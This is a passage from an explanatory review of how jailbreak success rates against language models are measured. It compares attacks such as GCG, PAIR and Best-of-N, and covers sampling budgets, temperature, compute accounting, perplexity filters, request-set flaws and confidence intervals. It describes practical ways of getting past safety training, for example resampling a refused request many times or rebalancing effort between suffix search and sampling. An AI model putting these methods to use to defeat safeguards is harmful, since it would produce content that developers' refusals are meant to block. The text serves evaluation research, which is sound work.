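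Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 configurations of temperature and related settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. GCG ran 500 search steps and generated a single response to the final suffix. Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, with a small loss where the scoring model picked the wrong response. GCG's rate of 0.31 is based on one response per request.

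By the formula above, any request with at least a 1% chance per response would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation. At 1%, the same request would count as a success for GCG about one time in a hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, for example by judging responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that the search passes through.

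They did not run that test, but they repeated the other half of the experiment with 49 responses from each configuration. The one-shot rate on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 for nearly every configuration. That is below GCG's 0.31, so a comparison of single responses might well have put GCG ahead. But the two rates come from separate experiments and are too close to support a firm ranking.

### The same request, asked again

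If 392 tries can make a weak method look strong, the natural control is to send the unchanged request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from a large study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. In that study, each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per request, but the no-attack baseline had only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline was 0.31.

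Sampling 50 responses to each unmodified request at temperature 2.0 raised the rate on the same model to 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most had stayed below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But repeated sampling alone did about as well as the strongest attack in the study, and apparently better than most of the others. We can credit an attack's prompts with its any-of-K rate only if that rate is higher than the rate for unmodified requests at the same K.

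In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a similar experiment at a less extreme temperature of 0.8, the default in the popular program Ollama. They sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. They had already tested the same requests in their main benchmark, with one response each.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
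| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |

The model resists every plain request according to the one-shot figures, but it fails on half of them according to the strictest of the three any-of-100 figures. Both can easily be true. If each of the 50 requests had a 0.7% chance of success per response, an experimenter who collected one response to each would most likely see no successes. After 100 responses to each, about half the requests would have succeeded at least once.

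The 100% figure exaggerates the danger. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A judge that errs occasionally also has 100 chances per request to count a failure as a success. After reading responses themselves, the researchers estimated that about 42% of requests had a real success, but this estimate is informal and based on one author's own sense of what counts.

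Nguyen and colleagues take the result as a sign that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. They do not determine how much of the increase is an artefact of sampling, such as incoherent responses that the judge wrongly counts as successful attacks. The manual estimate suggests that much of the increase is real, at least for this model from 2023.

On the same 50 requests and with the same language-model judge, GCG succeeded on 18% with one response per request, while plain repetition succeeded on 50%. This doesn't show that repetition is the better attack, because it got more responses per request. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 for Generation Exploitation was inconclusive for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues recommend two baselines for any attack that gets several responses: the unchanged request asked once, and the unchanged request asked as many times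 as the attack. The difference between the two baselines is the gain from extra attempts, and the difference between the attack and the second baseline is the gain from the attack's prompts.

### What temperature changes

Huang and colleagues also concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. The repeated experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat partly contradicts this. As the temperature rose, the any-of-49 rate increased, but the one-shot rate barely changed until the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate also increased when tokens could be sampled from a wider range.

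The average success rate stayed level because changes in both directions cancelled out. At low temperature, the model responds to a given request in much the same way each time, so most requests either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while those that had almost never succeeded became slightly more likely to.

A made-up set of ten requests shows the effect. At low temperature, two requests always succeed and eight never do. The one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%, since repeating a request never changes the outcome. At high temperature, the first two succeed 60% of the time and the other eight 10% of the time. The one-shot rate is still (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 20%. But a request that succeeds 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses, so the any-of-49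 rate rises above 99%.

The one-shot rate is not always so steady. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues saw it rise more clearly with temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues varied the attacked model's temperature between 0 and 1 and found changes of up to 18 points in no consistent direction. They concluded that papers need not report the temperature. That may be reasonable for the rates they studied, which don't count an attack as successful just because an occasional response is. But a paper that gave an any-of-K rate without the temperature would omit one of the settings that matter most.

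Many evaluations avoid the issue by running the model at temperature zero. Beyer and colleagues call this the dominant practice and object that deployed chatbots rarely run that way. A model that refuses at temperature zero may still give a harmful answer in a noticeable share of real conversations, where a suffix that worked in the evaluation may also be unreliable.

### Rankings that depend on the count

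Changing K can also change which attack has the higher success rate. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, with the HarmBench requests. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random letter changes. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per request, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. The model, requests and judge stayed the same, so only the number of attempts explains the reversal.

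Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, though it is harder to interpret. The two attacks involved, DeepInception and rewriting, use no gradients. DeepInception wraps the request in a fixed science-fiction template, while rewriting has the attacked model rephrase the request over several rounds.

| Attack | First set-up | Success | Second set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
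| DeepInception | one response | 32% | five responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | one search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the first set-up and trailed by 50 in the second, where both attacks had at most five responses per request, although rewriting still needed extra model calls to rephrase the prompts and check for refusals. Rewriting's success rate fell from 64% in the first set-up to 16% in the second, where it had fewer responses and also one starting point instead of five, which limits the prompts it can explore. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

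DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% is easier to interpret, because only the number of responses per request changed, from one to five. If all 50 requests had been equally hard and the responses independent, the rate would have risen to 1 − 0.68⁵, or 85%. A lower figure is expected when some requests are much harder than others. The four extra responses still brought DeepInception roughly level with rewriting, which had scored 64% in the first set-up.

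## How much does the rate depend on the attacker's budget?

Sampling more responses per request raises an attack's any-of-K rate even if its prompts get no better. An attacker with white-box access can also run a larger search, testing more suffixes before any response is judged. For GCG, the size of the search is the number of steps times the number of candidate suffixes tested at each step.

Researchers use the name GCG for searches of very different sizes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used one of the smallest, while Zou and colleagues and Chao and colleagues used the largest in this table.

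| Run | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidate evaluations per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues; Chao and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |

The largest search tests 200 times as many candidates as the smallest. If finding a suffix that works takes 300 steps, the request counts as resisted when the search stops earlier, even though a longer search would have succeeded.

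Computing time is probably the main reason for the small searches. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one GPU to run ten steps of GCG on 200 requests, depending on model size. Multiplying by 200 gives 600 to 2,000 hours for a full-sized search on one model. This estimate is rough because part of the measured time went into generating and judging responses, which a standard run does only once per request.

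### Measuring an attack in computation

Computer security engineers often describe a system's strength by its work factor, the computational effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models. If an attacker is allowed ten attempts, the attack counts as a success whether the model complies on the first attempt or only on the tenth, although the latter takes ten times the effort.

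They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. One forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations for a text of L tokens, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For their version of GCG, the cost of one step is

cost = (128 + 3) × 2 × N × L_search + 2 × N × L_response + 2 × N_judge × L_judge

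The first term covers the search, which uses 128 forward passes to test the candidates and one gradient computation that Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more passes. L_search is the length of the request plus the suffix. The other terms cover the model's response and the judge's verdict on it.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a search length of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes 2 × 8 billion × 100 = 1.6 trillion operations, or 1.6 TFLOPs. The search part of each step takes 131 times that, about 210 TFLOPs. A 250-token response adds 4 TFLOPs. The judge also has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads about 2,000 tokens, which adds 32 TFLOPs. Ten such steps take roughly 2,500 TFLOPs. With 512 candidates and 500 steps, the same formula gives about 412,000 TFLOPs for the search alone.

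A risk-compute curve shows how the success rate grows with the amount of computation the attacker uses. For each limit on the number of steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues compute the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation used per request. The attack stops on each request once it succeeds. In a hypothetical example with four requests and 200 TFLOPs per step, the attack succeeds on the first request at step 1, the second at step 2, the third at step 4, and never on the fourth.

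| Steps allowed | Requests with a success | Average TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 200 |
| 2 | 50% | 350 |
| 4 | 75% | 550 |
| 10 | 75% | 850 |

Plotting the second column against the third gives the curve, which Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise with two numbers. The first, compute to 50% risk, is the average computation per request at the point where half the requests have succeeded, here 350 TFLOPs. This average includes failed requests, so each success takes twice as much computation: four requests at 350 TFLOPs each yield two successes, or 700 TFLOPs per success. If the attack never reaches 50%, they record the value as infinite, which means only that their budget of ten steps was not enough.

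Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation. This is the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1, and is about 0.48 in the example. But the values in the published tables are in thousandths of risk per TFLOP, so their calculation must include another division that the definition leaves out.

The totals don't agree with the compute formula either. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG reached 50% risk on Tulu 3 base, an 8-billion-parameter model, after an average of 59.3 TFLOPs. But every request goes through at least one step, and by the formula a single step takes more than 210 TFLOPs. The paper's pseudocode offers a partial explanation, because the judge reads a response before the first search, so an immediate success would need no search. The response and verdict should still take 36 TFLOPs, yet a template attack that uses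 compute for nothing else reached 50% on the same model at 9.2 TFLOPs.

The TFLOP figures are therefore not a reliable measure of the compute an attack actually requires. Comparisons between models within the tables are more reliable, as long as the unexplained difference affects all the models similarly. The success rates don't depend on the formula used to calculate TFLOPs.

### What happened in ten steps

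Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and JailBroken on the 200 HarmBench requests, repeating each run with ten random seeds. JailBroken wraps the request in a randomly chosen template at each step. Each attack had at most ten steps, and Llama 3.1 8B judged a response at every step. The success rates are therefore any-of-10 rates, even for GCG, which normally gets one judged response.

Because the judge reads the first response before any search, a ten-step run contains at most nine swaps that can affect the result. Each swap replaces one token, so at least 11 of the 20 placeholder tokens are still in the suffix at the end.

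To study model size, they compared three versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

| Model | GCG success | GCG compute to 50% risk | JailBroken success | JailBroken compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 20 TFLOPs | 99% | 8 TFLOPs |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 174 TFLOPs | 98% | 13 TFLOPs |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 400 TFLOPs | 94% | 23 TFLOPs |

The compute needed to reach 50% with GCG rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG, but hardly more resistant to templates that need little compute. Most of the twentyfold rise, however, follows from the formula. The 7B model has 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, so each step takes about 14 times as much compute even if the model is just as easy to break. Dividing by size gives 40 TFLOPs per billion parameters for the 0.5B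 model, 58 for the 3B and 57 for the 7B. By this measure, the 7B model is no more resistant than the 3B. The judge uses a fixed amount of compute, which makes up the largest share of the total for the smallest model, so the difference between 0.5B and 3B may be larger than these figures suggest.

The right calculation depends on the question. An attacker has to run the whole computation, so the 7B model takes more compute to attack. Compute per parameter is more informative about whether its safety training is harder to overcome, and so is the fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73%. That fall is better evidence for an effect of size, though it also comes from ten steps on one family of models.

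Tulu 3's developers released the same 8B model after each training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. The base model has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers where one is preferred. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

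| Tulu 3 8B after | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The base model's 100% is weak evidence about the attacks, since nobody has trained that model to refuse. Among the other three versions, the one after SFT resisted every attack best, and the one after RLVR, which a developer would normally release, did worst. The difference between DPO and RLVR is clear only for JailBroken. For GCG the two are level within the margin of error, and on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, they switched order in the budget an attack required. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference data contain too few adversarial examples and that the rewards used in RLVR may weaken refusals, but they didn't test either explanation.

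GCG succeeded 31% of the time on the SFT version, and PAIR 42%. PAIR was also seven times as computationally efficient on average, so for an attacker with a small budget, GCG's disadvantage is larger than the success rates suggest.

The third comparison was between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on the safety-trained version |
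|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |

The safety training nearly doubled GCG's success rate but reduced PAIR's by 23 points. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, although the two benchmarks share some requests and so are not independent checks. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to the training data, because the developers trained the model on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which resemble PAIR's prompts much more than GCG's suffixes.

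That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is", and the safety-trained model may be more willing to begin that way. The judge also read the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, which could inflate PAIR's results. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR had turned a request about pirated downloads into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the answer as a success. The comparison still shows that one attack is not enough to decide whether safety training has helped.

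Under PAIR, the ranking of the two models also depended on the budget. The original model resisted better when little computation was available, and the safety-trained one did better only as the attack continued. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, within a single model, the computation an attack needed varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm. Some GCG suffixes also worked on a model other than the one they were optimised on.

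### From five steps to 250

The result of a ten-step attack is a poor guide to what a full run would achieve. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and saved the prompt from every step. Then they sampled many responses to each saved prompt at temperature 0.7 and had a judge score them. This let them calculate what an attacker would have achieved with fewer steps or more responses.

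The table gives GCG's success rate when the search stops after 5 or 250 steps and the judge is given 1 or 50 responses to the resulting prompt. Two of the models have defences. One uses circuit breaking, and the other, the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, was trained to return to a refusal after starting to comply.

| Model | 5 steps, 1 response | 250 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 50 responses |
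|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 1% | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

With 50 responses, the two defended models look about equally resistant after five steps, with attack success rates of 7% and 4%. After 250 steps, the attack succeeds on 11% of requests against the circuit-breaking model and 52% against the deeply aligned model, a difference that a five-step test would have missed.

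A short search may also add almost nothing to the success rate. Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B the plain requests, with no suffix, and got a success rate of 46% with 50 responses to each. Five steps of GCG with the same number of responses gave the same rate. The two figures come from different experiments, possibly at different temperatures, but there is no evidence in them that the five steps helped. The next 245 steps raised the rate to 79%, so a long search clearly helps.

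These results affect how to interpret Ehghaghi and colleagues' success rates, which come from at most nine swaps and ten responses. A longer run can add few successes on models as easy to break as the smallest Qwen2.5. But for Qwen3-4B, at 36%, and Tulu 3 after SFT, at 31%, ten steps are too few to show whether the rate would level off at 40% or approach 100% in a full run. A full run could also change how these models rank.

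### Searching or asking again

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation must decide how to divide it between searching for a better suffix and generating more responses to one that is already fairly good. Standard GCG uses almost all of it for the search. It generates only one response, which Beyer and colleagues calculate takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

They also found that one GCG step takes as much computation as sampling about 92 responses of 256 tokens each, so 250 steps take as much as 23,000 responses. One step is equivalent to 35 responses for PAIR and 392 for the version of GCG that uses the REINFORCE objective.

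Moving some of this computation from search to sampling raised the measured success rates by up to 37 percentage points, with total computation held equal. A shorter search followed by 100 to 200 sampled responses matched the harm of a standard attack with the least computation, in the best cases about a hundredth of what the standard attack needed. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the best mix used 500 responses or close to it. Beyer and colleagues tried no more than 500, so the optimum may be higher.

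On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 1,000 responses to each unchanged request gave a success rate of 65% and took only about as much compute as 11 GCG steps. However, 250 steps and 50 responses reached 79%, so the search succeeded on some requests where 1,000 repetitions had failed.

Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from later steps with the first prompt of each run, sampling the same number of responses for every prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the run went on. In the other attacks, more steps may raise the reported rate mainly because each step is another attempt. Even GCG mainly made refusals rarer, much as Zhu and colleagues had found, without making the remaining answers more harmful.

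How the attacker divides effort between optimization steps and sampled responses also affects how models rank. With 250 steps and one response, Gemma 3 1B looks more resistant than Llama 3.1 8B, with an attack success rate of 20% compared with 37%. With 50 responses, the order reverses, and the rates are 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma occasionally producing severely harmful responses, which a single sample usually misses.

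The best objective for GCG also depends on the budget. Beyer and colleagues tried one that has no target string and instead makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, which increases the variety of its responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, after 250 steps, this objective did worse than the usual target with one response (29% against 37%) and slightly better with 50 (84% against 79%). After only five steps, its advantage with 50 responses was larger (64% against 46%).

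All four models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best division of effort may be different for larger ones.

### What should count as the budget?

Ehghaghi and colleagues use FLOPs because these don't depend on the hardware and can be added up across gradients, candidate tests and calls to an attacker model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects that this sum combines resources that an attacker cannot exchange for one another. Computation on the attacker's own machine is limited only by its cost, whereas a commercial provider may limit queries or suspend an account that sends too many suspicious ones. Outsiders can also only estimate the FLOPs of a closed model.

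He et al. instead count calls to the attacked model, with each generated response as one call. They tested 11 black-box attacks with up to 100 calls per request and reported the success rate after each call. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, in which an attacker model refines several lines of prompts at once, had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N jailbreaking. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%.

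Counting calls to the target model leaves out the work an attack does between those calls. ReNeLLM, the most successful attack in the comparison, averaged 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it may call its attacker model many times before sending each prompt. He and colleagues therefore report calls to the attacker model separately. They found no attack driven by a language model that was efficient by both measures.

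The problem is much worse for gradient attacks. He et al. tested none, but under their definition, an attacker who runs GCG on a private copy of the model and sends only the final suffix has made one call. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for running such attacks, defines a query as one forward pass, so the same run would take more than 256,000 queries. Ehghaghi et al. count each GCG step as one query, however many candidates it tests, so they would count 500 queries.

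The same confusion affects comparisons between attacks, such as Chao and colleagues' 256,000 queries for GCG against 10 for PAIR. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues instead count forward passes for both attacks, including one for every token that PAIR's two models write. Each model writes up to 60 responses of 500 tokens, so PAIR needs up to 60,000 passes per request, about a quarter of GCG's 256,000. These passes also differ in how much computation they take, because testing a GCG candidate means processing many tokens at once, while writing a response adds one token at a time and can reuse earlier results.

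The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox records forward passes, elapsed time and FLOPs, and it measures the search for a prompt separately from the sampling of responses to it. A single total would not show that GCG uses nearly all its compute on the search, while Best-of-N uses nearly all of its compute on responses.

Elapsed time is easy to measure and is what an attacker experiences. Geisler and colleagues, for example, compared attacks at 60 seconds per request. But a faster processor or better code allows more steps in the same minute, so a model can appear less resistant in one study than in another when only the hardware differs.

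Money is the most useful unit for judging who can afford an attack, and FAR.AI's security leaderboard ranks models by it. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't measure prices, but they argue that rankings by FLOPs also hold for time, energy or dollars, because FLOPs can be converted into each by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract. This is true only if the same factor applies to every attack, and two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ in price. GCG can process its candidates in large parallel batches, which keeps a processor busy, while generating a response token by token often leaves it waiting for memory. Beyer and colleagues caution that savings in FLOPs from sampling become savings in time only with suitable batching.

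### Limits on the text

An evaluation can also limit what the attacker may send. GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, which a provider could reject automatically. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of filtering into a rule that applies equally to every attack and model, and also reports the attacker's FLOPs.

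They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens of text and code. From these counts, they estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. The perplexity of a passage is the inverse of the average probability, using the geometric mean:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

Boreiko and colleagues calculate the perplexity of every window of eight tokens, which contains seven neighbouring pairs, and reject a prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. They chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows of natural text pass. For comparison, a window would have a perplexity of 100 if each pair had a probability of 1 in 100.

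Ordinary GCG suffixes almost never satisfy the rule. But when Boreiko and colleagues changed GCG to consider only swaps that did, its average success rate across ten models fell only from 28% to 24%. PRS, a stronger attack that combines a hand-written template with random changes to a suffix, fell from 89% to 82%. PAIR, whose prompts already read naturally, stayed at 13%. Once the other attacks had to follow the same rule, those designed to produce natural text no longer had an advantage.

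This limit depends on the chosen threshold. In a smaller test with 50 requests, a stricter threshold that only 95% of natural text passes held PRS to about 25% on Llama 2 7B, but it would also block many more innocent users. The rejection rate also varies by language. The rule rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29% of their German translations, 69% of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese ones.

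A limit on the text can also change how much computation an attack needs. Boreiko and colleagues compared their rule with one that uses Llama 2 to calculate perplexity. PRS succeeded on 62% of requests under either rule, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the second because the attacker had to run a language model to check the candidates. With a fixed budget, the second rule could therefore make the model appear more resistant.

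Boreiko and colleagues think such resistance gives a false sense of security, because successful prompts still exist and only take more computation to find. Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, consider increasing the computation required a legitimate aim of defence, because real attackers have finite budgets. Each view suits a different attacker. A 4.5-fold increase might deter someone who rents a processor by the hour, but it offers little protection against someone who can wait 4.5 times as long or who finds a more efficient search.

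## How much does the rate depend on the set of requests?

Two evaluations can use the same model, attack and budget and still report different success rates because their requests differ. The rate will be high if the list contains many requests that the model would have answered without the attack, and low if most of the list concerns one topic that the model always refuses.

### The sets in common use

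Five public sets of requests appear often in this research. In 2023, Zou and colleagues released AdvBench with GCG, and Huang and colleagues released MaliciousInstruct with Generation Exploitation. In 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues) introduced a more varied set, *JailbreakBench* introduced a smaller one without repeated requests, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced one meant to avoid the faults that Souly, Lu and colleagues had found in earlier sets.

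| Set | Requests | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | An uncensored language model, imitating examples by the researchers |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | A language model |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text only | The researchers, by hand |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 55% new, 18% from AdvBench, 27% from HarmBench and a 2023 competition |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sets and documents |

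Zou and colleagues made AdvBench by writing 50 requests themselves, then showing a random five to an uncensored version of Vicuna and asking it for ten more. They repeated the last step until they had enough. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide for writing requests that would break laws or widely held norms.

HarmBench has seven categories of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. JailbreakBench has ten, and StrongREJECT has six with at least 50 requests in each. JailbreakBench also pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so an evaluator can check whether a defence refuses everything on that topic.

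Papers that report results on HarmBench may use different subsets of its requests. Of its 400 text requests, 200 are self-contained and resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with supporting material. One request in the last group includes a profile of a fictional voter and asks for an email to persuade her of a false claim about election fraud. Ehghaghi and colleagues used 200 requests. Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 in one experiment and all 300 that don't involve copyright in another.

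GCG also needs a target string for each request. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench supply them, but StrongREJECT does not, so anyone who runs GCG on it has to write their own, as *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) did. Teams that write different targets run somewhat different attacks on the same requests.

### Repeated and ambiguous requests

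Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the repetition more systematically by scoring the similarity of every pair of requests in a set. At a threshold of 0.95, which they describe as near-identical, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests had at least one match. At 0.85, about 89% did.

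There is no standard threshold for counting two requests as duplicates, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of those problems were unique. HarmBench had a much smaller share of duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, compared with 3.5% in the GSM8K sample of the same size.

Repetition gives some topics extra weight. A model that never explains how to make a bomb resists 24 AdvBench requests for that one reason, which adds 4.6 percentage points to its resistance rate. Repetition also makes a set less informative than its size suggests. If 100 requests form 50 near-identical pairs, and both requests in a pair always have the same outcome, testing all 100 provides no more information than testing one from each pair.

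Removing the duplicates has a drawback too. Chao and colleagues made a pruned version of AdvBench that many later papers use, usually with 50 requests. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises it for having roughly one request per topic, which is too few to distinguish one kind of harm from another.

Other requests are ambiguous or impossible to judge. AdvBench includes a request for a plan for an "eco-terrorism" attack that would damage the environment, which seems to be a misunderstanding of the word. MaliciousInstruct includes a question about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Another set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model probably doesn't have. Harmless requests make the model look less resistant than it is. Unanswerable ones can make it look more resistant, or leave the judge to decide whether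 an invented answer counts.

Souly and colleagues limited their set to requests that the latest models from several major providers refused and for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. Because of the first condition, those models have a success rate near zero before any attack, but other models might answer some of the requests without one.

These faults spread when researchers reuse old sets. The interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners who reused a dataset rarely challenged its definitions of harm, although some complained that its prompts differed only superficially.

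### How far chance can move the rate

Even a set of flawless requests is only a sample. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues take the case of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. If those requests are a random draw from a larger population, the standard error of the 50% success rate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, from 42% to 58%. If researchers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's true rate. For 25 successes in 50 requests, the observed rate is also 50%, but the standard error is 0.071 and the interval runs from 36% to 64%. The exact method that Beyer and colleagues use gives slightly wider intervals, 41.7% to 58.3% for the first case and 35.5% to 64.5% for the second.

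A comparison of two models is even less certain, because both rates vary by chance. The figures below are in percentage points and apply to success rates near 50%, with a separate sample of requests for each model.

| Requests per model | Margin on one rate | Smallest observed gap that is significant | True gap that a test finds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | ±10 | 14 | 20 |
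| 400 | ±5 | 7 | 10 |

The last two columns differ because chance can shrink an observed gap as easily as enlarge it. If two models truly differ by 20 points, about half of all experiments with 50 requests per model will show a smaller gap and fail to detect the difference. The gaps in the table are smaller when rates are near 0% or 100%. For example, with 100 requests per model and rates near 10%, an observed gap of about 8 points is significant.

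Most studies give both models the same requests, which can make the comparison more sensitive. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests to model A and 20 of 100 to model B. If these were separate samples, the gap would not be significant (p ≈ 0.10). But if the requests were the same and the attack succeeded on A for all 20 requests where it succeeded on B, the models would differ on only ten requests, all in the same direction. That would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If the attack instead succeeded on 25 requests only for A and 15 only for B, the totals would be the same but the gap would again not be significant. A reader can't tell these cases apart unless the paper publishes the outcome of each request.

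Beyer and colleagues tested a claim in an OpenAI paper that the company's o1 model complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models. They used a test for separate samples and estimated the counts from a published chart.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
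| Harmless requests handled correctly (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The first difference is significant and the second is not, so these public sets alone don't support both parts of the claim. The same four-point gap would have needed about 400 harmless requests to be significant. Beyer and colleagues stress that OpenAI's overall conclusion is still well supported, because the company also tested on larger internal sets.

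### Requests unlike those in the set

A confidence interval accounts only for the random variation in drawing requests from one population. For AdvBench, that population is roughly the requests an uncensored Vicuna writes after seeing five examples. Generating 10,000 requests this way could shrink the margin of error to one percentage point, but the experimenter would still know little about how the model handles other kinds of harmful request.

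Beyer and colleagues describe the usual request sets as short, repetitive, single-turn and entirely in English. They suspect this narrowness helps explain why some very simple attacks work, such as putting a request into the past tense or translating it. A model can refuse nearly every request phrased like those in AdvBench and still answer the same requests in a different form. Researchers can't calculate the resulting error in the measured rate from the set's own results, so they need new requests that differ in language, length and style to estimate it.

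### Fifty requests, but which fifty?

Many papers use only part of a set of requests. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. Researchers may want to save computation, concentrate on harder requests or drop poor ones, but they often document little or nothing about how they chose.

Suppose an attack would succeed on 200 of the 400 text requests in HarmBench. Random subsets of 50 would mostly give success rates between 37% and 63%. A subset of 50 chosen in some other way could give any rate from 0% to 100%, because it could be made up entirely of failures, entirely of successes, or any mix of the two. Researchers can shift the rate even when they choose requests honestly. Dropping requests that the model answers without an attack removes easy successes, and dropping confusing requests may remove failures.

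If two papers use different undisclosed subsets, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the requests. A standard error doesn't help, because it assumes the requests were drawn at random. Later researchers then have to rerun the older attacks on their own subset. Beyer and colleagues therefore argue that subsampling saves one team's computation but increases the field's total. They recommend using full sets, or small subsets that a dataset's creators fix in advance.

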